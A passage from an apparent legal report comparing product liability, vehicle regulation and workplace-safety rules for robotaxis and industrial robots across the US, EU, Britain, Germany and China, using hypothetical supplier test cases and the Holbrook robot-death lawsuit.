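Two robotaxis of the same model can come under different rules if one reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The 1985 directive, which still governs the first, already made component makers strictly liable together with the maker of the finished product. It also contained the finished-product defence and the ban on using contracts to exclude liability to injured people.

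But it does not mention software and has no rules on disclosure or presumptions of defect. It also does not restrict the defence for defects that arise later. In case D, the supplier of an older car's platform could argue that a downloaded update is not a product, and that the platform was sound when sold.

The pedestrian might argue that the update itself reached the market in 2027 and is therefore a new product under the new directive. Her argument is stronger if the update substantially modified the car, because the directive then treats the modified car as newly supplied. Whether a small update counts as a new product is unsettled.

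Under the new directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The ten years restart after a substantial modification but not after a routine update.

### Britain: the Consumer Protection Act and its review

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the 1985 directive, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Identical accidents in Belfast and Glasgow could therefore come under different product liability laws.

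Pinsent Masons, another law firm, summarises the Act as applying to physical products. A driving computer with its software installed should qualify, so the pedestrian has a reasonably good claim in case A. In case D, the supplier could argue that a download is not a product, and she might then have to prove negligence. She may not need to sue either company at first, because a separate British law can make the vehicle's insurer pay her before it pursues anyone else.

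Bevan (2019) raised these problems in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, complaining that it was unclear whether the Act covered all types of software. Bevan thought a company like Tesla could fairly easily use the defence for cutting-edge technology, and criticised the lack of compulsory product liability insurance.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is now reviewing the Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of how a ten-year limit should work for software that keeps changing. In October 2026 the Commission published provisional proposals, which the Law Commission's *Product liability* page summarises. Most of them would bring Britain closer to the EU:

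- Software and AI systems would be products, including when a customer downloads them.
- Importantly for component suppliers, the existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products.
- Courts could presume a defect in cases with exceptional difficulties of proof, and the defendant could rebut the presumption. A separate mechanism would share the risk between the parties.
- The ten-year limit would restart after a producer substantially modified its product, and would rise to 25 years for latent harm.

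"Exceptional" difficulties may be harder to show than the "excessive" ones in the directive. If so, case B would be harder to win in London than in Munich.

Two other British initiatives could affect platform suppliers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their AI. The objection would apply to licence terms like NVIDIA's, which the EU directive also does little to restrict. Martin's *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026) reports that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches.

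The Law Commission's consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a new law, so the 1987 Act will probably govern robotaxi accidents in Great Britain until at least 2028.

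## Whom vehicle regulation holds responsible

Product liability law determines who pays after an injury. Vehicle regulators need to identify a company before then, because someone must vouch for a car before it goes on sale, report its crashes, and recall it if it proves dangerous. The responsible entity is the company that a regulator holds answerable for these duties, usually the maker of the finished vehicle. Some rules let the company behind the driving system be the responsible entity, in which case a platform supplier may qualify if it sells the whole system.

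### America: manufacturers certify their own products

In the United States, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. No official approves a car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can later test cars and order a recall if they don't meet the standards.

Federal law distinguishes makers of vehicles from makers of "motor vehicle equipment", which includes any part of a vehicle. An equipment maker must certify a part only if there is a standard for that part. There is a standard for brake hoses, so the hose firm in the first section's example must certify its hoses. A platform supplier has nothing to certify, because no standard exists for driving computers, operating systems or guardrails. A company that fits a driving system to another firm's new car before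 the car is first sold is an "alterer", and must certify that the altered car still meets the standards.

The standards contain almost nothing about how an automated system should drive, so a robotaxi can meet all of them and still misjudge pedestrians. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. That is much easier with a brake hose than with a driving model, which may pass every test and still fail in situations the tests don't cover.

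### Who recalls a defective part

The duty to recall is wider than the duty to certify. It covers any defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether or not a standard exists for the part. A defect in performance counts even if no part breaks. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo, which develops the driving system, carried out the recall itself, although other companies build its cars.

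If a part was in the car at the first sale, a defect in the part is legally also a defect in the car. Who must report it to NHTSA depends on how many vehicle makers used the part:

- If only one did, either that company or the supplier can file the report, and one report satisfies the duty of both.
- If several did, the supplier must report the part, and each vehicle maker must report its own affected vehicles.

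A company must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days after determining that it exists. Owners then get a free repair. NHTSA does not decide how the companies involved divide the cost, which depends on their contracts.

Takata's airbags are the best-known example of a supplier's defect that reached many brands. In May 2015 Takata told NHTSA that its inflators, then in about 34 million vehicles in the United States, could rupture and throw metal at the people inside. The carmakers recalled their own vehicles and replaced the inflators. Takata filed for bankruptcy two years later, leaving the carmakers to pay much of the cost.

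In case D, where a software update delays the sensor data, the supplier would have to report the update if several developers had installed it, even if only one car had hit anyone. Because the update arrived after the first sale, it may count as replacement equipment, for which the equipment's own maker is responsible.

Whether case A requires a recall depends on how often the computer fails. One random failure within the specified rate would not normally require one, but a bad batch of chips would. In case B, the developer would probably have to recall its driving software. The supplier would also have to recall the guardrail if it approved similar paths in other companies' cars. In case C, the fault is in where the developer mounted the computer, so the supplier has nothing to recall.

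A supplier that makes equipment must also tell NHTSA about claims and notices alleging that a defect in its product killed someone, even if it thinks the allegation is wrong.

### Crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has also collected crash reports under its Standing General Order from companies it names, including vehicle makers, developers of driving systems and operators. A platform supplier has to report only if NHTSA has named it. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the third amended version of the order was in force in June 2026. A named company must report a Level 4 crash within five days of learning of it if the car hit a pedestrian, someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag inflated. In all four test cases, the report would be due long before anyone knew which component had failed.

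Regulators can penalise a company for incomplete crash reports even if the crash was mostly someone else's fault. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. It also recalled the software in 950 cars.

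### The SELF DRIVE Act and its safety case

Congress has tried for almost a decade to write a law for self-driving cars. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act unanimously in 2017. The Senate's version failed the next year because opponents thought it would override too much state law, and trial lawyers objected that companies could force victims into private arbitration. A second attempt in 2021 never got out of committee.

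The third, H.R. 7390, passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The details below come from a substitute text dated two days before the vote (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, 2026) and could change if the bill advances.

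Under this text, a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The safety case would have to cover:

- the system's hardware and software, including its computing capability, backups and sensors, and how they fit into the vehicle
- the operational design domain, and how the system drives within it
- the hazard analyses, and the criteria by which the manufacturer judged the system's performance acceptable
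- required abilities, such as responding properly to pedestrians and reaching a safe stop

The manufacturer would keep the safety case and hand it over on request, but NHTSA would not approve it, so the system would still rest on self-certification. The text also makes some useful contents optional, including the manufacturer's procedure for checking updates before release, where the mistake in case D might show up. But the planned NHTSA rule would require a safety case for every version of the driving system, so the developer could not rely on one written for an earlier version.

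A platform supplier that sells only a computer, an operating system and a guardrail would not need a safety case, because these do not make up a complete automated driving system. A supplier that sells complete driving software and the computer to run it, as NVIDIA does for some robotaxis, probably would need one.

Even that may be temporary, because NHTSA would have to issue a rule by September 2027 to replace any conflicting part of the original requirement. The rule would apply to vehicle makers and to companies that make driving systems for cars built without one. A company that sells a system to a carmaker for installation on the assembly line is in neither group, so it could argue that only the carmaker needs a safety case. The carmaker would still have to describe the supplier's computer and backups, so its contract should give it access to the evidence.

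### What the bill would mean for injured people

Under the substitute text, having a safety case "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so the pedestrian could still sue. Greenberg Traurig also concludes that the bill would create no new liability rules and would not shield manufacturers that comply. A safety case might help her, because it would record how much risk the developer had considered acceptable, and her lawyers could ask for it in court.

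Existing vehicle law contains a similar clause, but it has not protected every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a future NHTSA rule deliberately let developers choose between two kinds of guardrail, a defendant might use the same argument.

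The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill introduced in August, would go much further by barring common-law liability for failing to make or equip a vehicle to a level above the federal standards. No federal standard yet governs how a robotaxi treats pedestrians, so a court would have to decide whether a developer with no standard to exceed owes the pedestrian in case B anything. This risk is distant for now because the bill has only been introduced.

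H.R. 7390 would also replace the Standing General Order for vehicles with automated driving systems. Makers of these vehicles and systems would have 30 days to report a crash, or ten days after learning of it if that is later, instead of five days. In return, they would have to report their mileage every quarter. Mileage is needed to compare fleets' crash rates, since twenty crashes in 4 million miles is ten times the rate of twenty crashes in 40 million. The mileage requirement would normally end after five years.

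The main political dispute is over the bill's limits on state power. States could no longer ban a driving system whose maker had developed a safety case, or demand their own crash reports, but they would keep their traffic, registration and insurance laws. In June, Peters and colleagues reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill, which seems to have gone no further by early December.

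Its supporters had hoped to attach it to a larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. That bill passed a different House committee in May by 62 votes to 2, but its rules for automated vehicles cover only trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. Manufacturers would need a safety case to show that such a vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one.

The current transport law runs only until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*), and Democrats will control the House from January. Rick Larsen, who will probably lead its transport committee, does not want to start the transport bill from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). But any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress acts before then, the SELF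 DRIVE Act's sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

### California and Texas

While Congress debates, the states decide who may run robotaxis on their roads. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer or operator, since there is no driver to ticket. Greenberg Traurig notes that the state considers these notices when it makes permit decisions, so a company that receives too many may lose the right to operate. The law that created the notices also requires a hotline for emergency services and a way for them to talk to remote staff. When emergency services order vehicles out of an area, the company must act within two minutes.

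California counts a company as the manufacturer if it builds a self-driving car or adds self-driving technology to someone else's car. A firm that sells parts to that company is not the manufacturer. In the four test cases, the notice would therefore go to the developer or the operator, even in cases A and D, where the supplier's own product failed. A supplier that tests its own cars on public roads needs a permit and takes on the manufacturer's duties for those cars.

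Until late May 2026, Texas let companies start driverless services without a state permit. A company now needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The applicant certifies that its vehicles are insured and can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the driving system fails. It also gives the emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

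Since 2017, Texas law has treated the "owner of the automated driving system" as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. This works well if one company owns both the car and its software. But software companies usually license their programs and keep ownership, so on a literal reading, a supplier of complete driving software might be the operator of every car that runs it. A court would more likely treat the company that holds the state's authorisation as the operator. A supplier could remove some of the doubt by naming the operator in the contract.

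State rules also affect whether there is money to pay an injured person. According to Greenberg Traurig, California, Nevada and Arizona require about $5 million of insurance for driverless testing. That would cover only half of the pedestrian's $10 million.

### When another company converts the car

Some states protect carmakers from liability when another company converts their cars into self-driving ones. In Florida, a court must dismiss a claim against the original manufacturer if the alleged defect came from the conversion or from equipment the converter installed. The protection does not apply if the defect was already in the car when it left the factory.

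Suppose a robotaxi company buys ordinary vans and adds cameras, a computer and driving software. Someone injured because the software failed to brake can sue the robotaxi company but not the van's manufacturer. She can still sue the manufacturer if the injury happened because the van's original brake pipe burst.

Michigan has a similar rule, which also covers changes that someone else makes to self-driving equipment the carmaker installed. Another provision protects certain "subcomponent system producers", companies that install equipment to convert a vehicle. They are not liable for damage caused by another person's later modification of that equipment, unless the defect was there when they installed it.

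These laws follow the principle that a company should not be liable for what others did to its sound product. A platform supplier could make that argument in case C, where the developer put the computer in a hot compartment. But Florida's statute protects the maker of the original vehicle, and the platform is part of what the converter adds. Michigan's extra provision protects only producers that meet its definition, and a supplier that ships computers for others to install may not. Most suppliers would have to rely instead on the component parts doctrine, which leads to much the same result but leaves more for a court to weigh.

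The principle does not help with the supplier's own mistakes. The computer in case A was faulty when the developer installed it, and so was the update in case D.

Factory fitting also makes the carmaker's protection less certain. If the self-driving hardware that Lucid fits to Uber's robotaxis fails, Lucid would struggle to argue that someone else converted the car. Lucid has a better argument if Nuro's software fails, though a court might question whether adding software to a car built to run it counts as a conversion.

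Michigan also requires a carmaker that runs an automated ride service under a special state programme to assume liability for incidents in which the driving system is at fault. This applies even if the carmaker bought the system from a supplier.

### Britain: the authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires one company, called the authorised self-driving entity, to take general responsibility for how a self-driving car behaves. The government must authorise a car before it legally counts as self-driving, and the authorisation must name this company. The car must drive safely and legally without human monitoring, and the safety principles used to assess this must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

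The company in this role could be the vehicle's maker or the developer of its driving software. The Act requires it to have a good reputation and sound finances, and to be able to carry out the duties. For the Nissan robotaxi that uses Wayve's software, for example, either company might be suitable.

A platform supplier could also take the role if it met these conditions. This would be unwise for a supplier that sells only a computer and a guardrail, because it would be responsible for driving decisions made by another company's model. A supplier of the complete driving software is a much more natural candidate, and a carmaker with little software experience might insist that it take the role.

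If a robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, a licensed operator has separate duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. One company can be both the authorised entity and the operator. In the four test cases, the developer would probably be the authorised entity and the taxi company the operator.

The regulator can fine the authorised entity or the licensed operator, and can order either one to fix a problem or compensate the people affected. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. These duties are aimed at those two companies. If a supplier conceals a weakness from the developer, the developer may unknowingly give the regulator false information, so it has a strong reason to require full disclosure in the supply contract.

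The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots under special permits before then.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

The authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator, but under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer is the first to pay an injured pedestrian. She has to show what she lost and that an automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that any part was defective. If she was partly to blame, for instance because she ran out from behind a bus, the insurer can pay less.

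The pedestrian would therefore collect her money in the same way in all four test cases. The insurer can then claim from whoever is legally responsible, but it must work out whether the computer, the guardrail, the compartment or the update was at fault. In case D, it might have to argue that downloaded software is a product under Britain's 1987 Act, an argument the pedestrian no longer has to make.

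Under the 2018 Act, anyone who would have been liable to the injured person is liable to the insurer to the same extent, which is expensive for suppliers. In case A, an insurer that relied only on the developer's rights under the invented contract could recover no more than $2 million. Under the Act, it can bring the kind of claim the pedestrian had, which the contract does not cap, and recover the whole $10 million if it proves that the computer was defective.

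An insurance policy can exclude or limit cover for the insured person's own injuries if that person made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but in some of these cases it can recover the money from the insured person.

The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has formally recognised as automated. A pedestrian hit by a trial car without that status may have to bring an ordinary claim.

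### Type approval in the European Union

In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, a technical service tests the vehicles, and approval from one member state is normally valid in the others. The manufacturer must then ensure that every vehicle it builds matches the approved type.

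EU law defines the manufacturer as the company responsible for the approval and for this conformity, even if it did not design or build everything itself. Volkswagen, for example, would answer to the authority for a robotaxi it builds around Mobileye's driving system. If one company builds a van and another later turns it into a robotaxi, each needs approval for its own stage. Michigan and Florida divide responsibility in a similar way, but in the EU the companies settle the division with the authority before any injury occurs.

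Regulation 2022/1426 sets the detailed rules for fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis in a defined area. The manufacturer must show that it manages safety throughout the vehicle's life, analyse the hazards, and let the approval authority check its safety concept and test the vehicle. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-relevant events. When the rules took effect in 2022, they allowed approval only for small series, which for cars meant up to 1,500 of a type per year.

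In January 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. The draft covers Level 3 and above, and also relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both versions require the manufacturer to show that the driving system is safe.

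EU rules let suppliers obtain approval for certain parts, such as tyres and headlamps, but provide no separate approval for a driving computer. A platform supplier's obligations therefore come mostly through the vehicle manufacturer. Under the UN's existing cybersecurity regulation, for instance, a carmaker must show how it manages risks from its suppliers, and in practice it will demand evidence from them.

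If a vehicle is dangerous, its manufacturer must correct the problem and inform the authority. The European Commission can fine a company up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules. Injured people receive none of that money, but a breach of a mandatory safety rule can help them prove a defect under the EU's new product liability directive.

### Germany: the manufacturer's duties and the keeper's insurer

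Germany added its own rules for driverless vehicles in 2021, and divided the work among three roles. The keeper, usually the operator, maintains the vehicle. A technical supervisor, who must be a human being, watches over it remotely and can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The manufacturer must:

- assess the risks, and show the authorities that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack
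- show that the vehicle's radio link is secure enough
- write a system description and an operating manual, and formally declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements
- offer training to the people who operate it
- tell the authorities at once if it discovers that someone has tampered with the vehicle

The manufacturer depends on its platform supplier for several of these. It cannot honestly vouch for the electronics if it knows nothing about their operating system, but the declaration is still the manufacturer's own.

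The pedestrian in Munich has an easier way to get compensation than the product liability claims in the previous section. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and she can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, this no-fault liability is limited to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the usual amount. If two people were hurt and their losses came to €14 million, they would have to show negligence or a defective product to collect the remaining €4 million. The insurer can try to recover what it paid from the developer or the supplier.

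### China's draft traffic law

China may hold carmakers more directly responsible. A draft traffic law would shift liability for violations and crashes from the driver to the carmaker while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). This would be a large change for private cars, because victims and police would otherwise hold the driver responsible.

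Shenzhen's 2022 rules, by contrast, hold the driver liable for a crash that is a self-driving car's fault. If the car has no driver, the owner or manager pays first and can then claim from the manufacturer for a defect.

The draft law could cause disputes between carmakers and suppliers. Huawei, for example, sells driving systems that several Chinese brands put in their cars. If one of those systems caused a crash in Level 3 mode, the car brand would presumably be held responsible and have to rely on its contract with Huawei to recover the cost. The test-case robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle, so the proposed Level 3 rule would not by itself determine who pays the pedestrian.

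### The systems compared

The last column of the table applies to suppliers that sell a platform without the driving software. A supplier that sells the complete driving system has more duties and may itself be the responsible entity.

| Jurisdiction | Responsible entity | Who pays the injured person first | The supplier's direct duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rules | Vehicle manufacturer; equipment makers too, for defects in their parts | No federal rule | Report and recall defective parts; report death claims; report crashes if NHTSA has named it |
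| California | Company that builds the self-driving car or adds the technology; operator | No special rule; the company must carry insurance | None, unless it runs its own test cars |
| Texas | Holder of the state authorisation | No special rule; the company must carry insurance | None |
| Michigan and Florida | For defects caused by a conversion, the converter instead of the original carmaker | No special rule for the test cases | None under the conversion laws, which mostly do not protect it either |
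| Britain | Authorised self-driving entity, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board can take over | The vehicle's insurer | None to the regulator; must repay the insurer if it would have been liable to the injured person |
| European Union | Manufacturer that holds the type approval | Usually the vehicle's insurer, under national law | Only for parts that have their own approval |
| Germany | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor, each for its own duties | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million without proof of fault | As in the rest of the EU |
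| China, draft law for Level 3 | Carmaker, while the system is active | Compulsory motor insurance up to a low limit, then probably the carmaker | None apparent in the draft |

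## Who answers for robots in workplaces

Vehicle regulators can usually hold one company responsible for a car, because cars leave the factory finished. An industrial robot often needs an integrator to turn it into a working system on the customer's floor, and the customer then decides how to run it. Most of the people the robot can hurt are the customer's employees, who in America usually cannot sue their employer over a workplace injury.

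Researchers found 77 robot accidents in American workplace-safety records from 2015 to 2022, according to Manufacturing Dive. The accidents caused 93 injuries, including finger amputations and fractures of the head, torso and legs.

### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

The robot manufacturer builds and sells the robot, the integrator sets it up for a particular job, and the employer runs the site. Either the manufacturer or the integrator can be the developer that buys a safety platform. A carmaker that designs its own assembly line is both integrator and employer.

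ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, follows this division. Part 1 of the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to give the robot safety functions such as an emergency stop, make each function as reliable as the standard specifies, consider whether a hacker could disable it, and tell the integrator about the remaining dangers. Part 2 requires integrators to assess the risks of the whole application, choose the safeguards, check that they work on site, and write instructions for the employer.

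That assessment includes the gripper and whatever it holds. An arm that moves gently enough to bump into someone harmlessly becomes dangerous if it is holding a knife, and only the integrator knows what the arm will hold.

ISO 10218 has no part for employers, whose duties come mainly from workplace law. Autonomous forklifts have a standard of their own, ISO 3691-4.

Walking robots do not fit either standard well. Cutting the power stops a robot arm, but it makes a humanoid fall over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is therefore writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In 2025 it was a working draft that still had to go through a committee draft and a vote by national standards bodies. In June 2026, NVIDIA described itself as an active contributor, so work was presumably still under way. Until the standard is finished, a humanoid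 maker can certify its electronics under IEC 61508 but has no dedicated international standard for how the robot should fall.

### What counts as a safety component in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots and autonomous forklifts but not road vehicles that need type approval, so it does not apply to the robotaxi in the four test cases.

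The regulation puts most duties on the machine's manufacturer, who must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. An integrator that joins six robots into one production line has made a new machine and is responsible for the line. An employer that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

A platform supplier has similar duties if it sells a safety component, which must meet four conditions:

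1. It is a physical or digital part, including software, designed or intended to fulfil a safety function.
2. The supplier puts it on the market separately from the machine.
3. Its failure would endanger people.
4. The machine could work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

A press works without a light curtain but not without a motor, so only the light curtain meets the fourth condition. The table classifies the parts of a robot platform under the definition, which no court has yet interpreted, so the classifications are predictions.

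| What the supplier sells | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects people and stops the robot | Yes | Stopping the robot is a safety function, and the robot can move without it |
| Separate safety controller | Yes | It exists to carry out safety functions |
| Main robot computer with a built-in safety processor | Uncertain | The robot needs a computer to work, but an ordinary one might do |
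| Operating system | Probably not | It keeps programs apart but does not itself protect anyone from the robot |
| Free example software for muting a forklift's sensors | Uncertain | Its purpose is safety, but the integrator must finish it |

As under the product liability directive, a supplier cannot escape the regulation just by giving its software away.

The supplier of a safety component must assess it and declare its conformity. The developer must still do the same for the finished machine, including how its parts affect each other. If the supplied part is not a safety component, normally only the developer makes a declaration.

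A different procedure applies to partly completed machinery, such as a bare robot arm, which cannot do a specific job until someone builds it into a machine. Its maker provides a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists both among the regulation's annexes. A platform computer probably does not qualify as partly completed machinery because it has no moving parts.

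A machine that lacks only the software for its intended job counts as a complete machine. A maker of humanoid robots therefore cannot pass its duties to customers by leaving them to download the software for warehouse work.

### Safety functions that learn

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. They include vehicle lifts and "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". If a manufacturer itself builds such a system into a machine, the outside assessor must examine that system.

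It is unclear whether this category includes software that learns during training but never changes after the supplier releases it, such as a camera program that recognises people. The regulation's preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out programmed functions. The finished camera program can no longer learn, but it recognises people because of its training, not because a programmer wrote rules for doing so.

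The broader reading seems more sensible. According to the preamble, these systems need outside assessment partly because they depend on data and are hard to understand, and both remain true after training stops. If the narrower reading is wrong, a supplier that relied on it has put a component on the market illegally.

If a notified body has already approved a component that the supplier sells separately, a robot maker does not need a second assessment merely because it builds the component in. This is a good commercial reason to buy a platform. A certificate from NVIDIA's inspection lab would not be enough, because the lab is not a notified body.

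CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the trade association for European farm machinery makers, adds that software that runs a safety function will have to store data each time it makes a decision. After an accident, these records could show whether the cameras failed to detect a worker or the decision program failed to respond to the cameras' warning.

### Changes to a robot in service

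A company that substantially modifies a machine must carry out a new conformity assessment and takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. Under the regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial if:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk; and
- it calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

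The product liability directive uses the same definition for machinery, so a warehouse that rewires its forklifts could become their manufacturer under both laws.

A software update is not necessarily a substantial modification. The robot maker's risk assessment should already cover the updates it foresees, but an update that only the platform supplier planned does not count as foreseen. If the supplier sends an update that lets a robot work twice as close to people, and the robot maker never considered such a change, whoever installs the update may have made a substantial modification.

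### The AI Act's written agreements

A developer can assess a machine properly only if its suppliers give it enough information. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that sells it under its own name, to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

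The 2026 amendments made the rule much weaker for robot makers. They postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 and ended the Act's direct application to machinery. The European Commission is to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead, much as the Act already leaves road vehicles to vehicle law.

The duty to make a written agreement will therefore probably not apply to a robot's safety system unless the Commission includes a similar duty. A robot maker that wants its supplier's test results should ask for them in the purchase contract.

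### Why injured workers sue the manufacturer

No federal rule deals specifically with robots, but American employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Federal rules also require guards on dangerous machines and a procedure called lockout, in which workers cut a machine's power and lock it off before they repair it. Safety inspectors can fine an employer that breaks these rules, but an injured worker receives none of the money.

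Workers' compensation, which is compulsory insurance in nearly every state, pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of their lost wages even if nobody was careless. It pays nothing for pain and suffering. In exchange for this coverage, the worker usually loses the right to sue the employer, a rule called the exclusive remedy.

The exceptions are narrow. LexisNexis' *Federal* (2016) describes a Michigan case in which a forklift operator was stacking materials on a raised floor when a 1,600-pound bag fell and killed a colleague below. The employer knew about the stacking method and that people walked underneath, but the family lost because Michigan law requires the employer to have known that an injury was certain. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Regina Lazo et al v. Mobil Oil Refining Corporation et al* (2014) mentions a California exception for fraudulent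 concealment, which covers employers who make a work injury worse by hiding it from the worker.

The exclusive remedy rule in workers' compensation does not protect robot manufacturers or integrators. A worker who wants full compensation therefore has to sue them, even if the employer was mostly to blame.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Ventra's affiliate Flex-N-Gate had bought robots from FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, and hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to turn them into assembly lines. The facts below come from *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion by Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan.

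Retractable walls divided the line into six zones. To enter one, a worker had to press a button, wait for a green light and lock the door open. This stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept running.

On 7 July 2015, a robot failed to pick up a misaligned hitch and stopped with its arm stretched across a lowered wall. Holbrook entered the robot's zone and apparently climbed over the wall into the next one, which still had power. After she moved the robot out of the way, sensors seem to have wrongly registered an empty space for a new part. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this. A robot from a third zone brought in another hitch and crushed her head. Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down the whole line.

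According to Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*, safety regulators fined the employer $7,000 because it was not using lockout when Holbrook entered the line. Her husband sued five companies, and Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death* notes that Ventra was not one of them. The case shrank as follows:

| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker with no machines involved | Alleged equipment supplier | Left the case in 2019, as Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* reports |
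| FANUC | Made the robots | Left in June 2021 by agreement |
| Flex-N-Gate | Bought the robots and the line | Won dismissal in September 2021, because it was neither manufacturer nor seller |
| Prodomax | Designed, built and installed the line | Still faced product liability claims |

Holbrook's husband argued that shutting down only one zone was negligent programming. Jarbou ruled that the husband could not bring an ordinary negligence claim because the control program was part of a product, so Michigan's product liability law applied. That law limits damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent.

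The defence lawyers Alexander and Stegmaier thought this was the first ruling to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law. They found it odd that the defendants had asked for this, since software companies normally don't want their software treated as a product. They also warned that claimants could point to how quickly companies can change software. In Holbrook's case, the safer version took hours to install.

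Prodomax argued that nobody could have expected a worker to climb the wall. Jarbou rejected this defence because the company's engineering manager had testified that the wall was there to stop people from climbing it. But the wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. Jarbou did not decide whether the line was defective.

Flex-N-Gate also wanted Prodomax to pay its legal bills. Its purchase terms, for an order worth about $3.5 million, required Prodomax to defend it against such claims, but Prodomax's quotation contained different terms. In October 2021, more than eight years after the order was placed, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan left it to a jury in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) to decide whether the quotation was a legal offer. If it was, the promise to defend Flex-N-Gate was never part of the contract.

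### The 2025 suit against Tesla and FANUC

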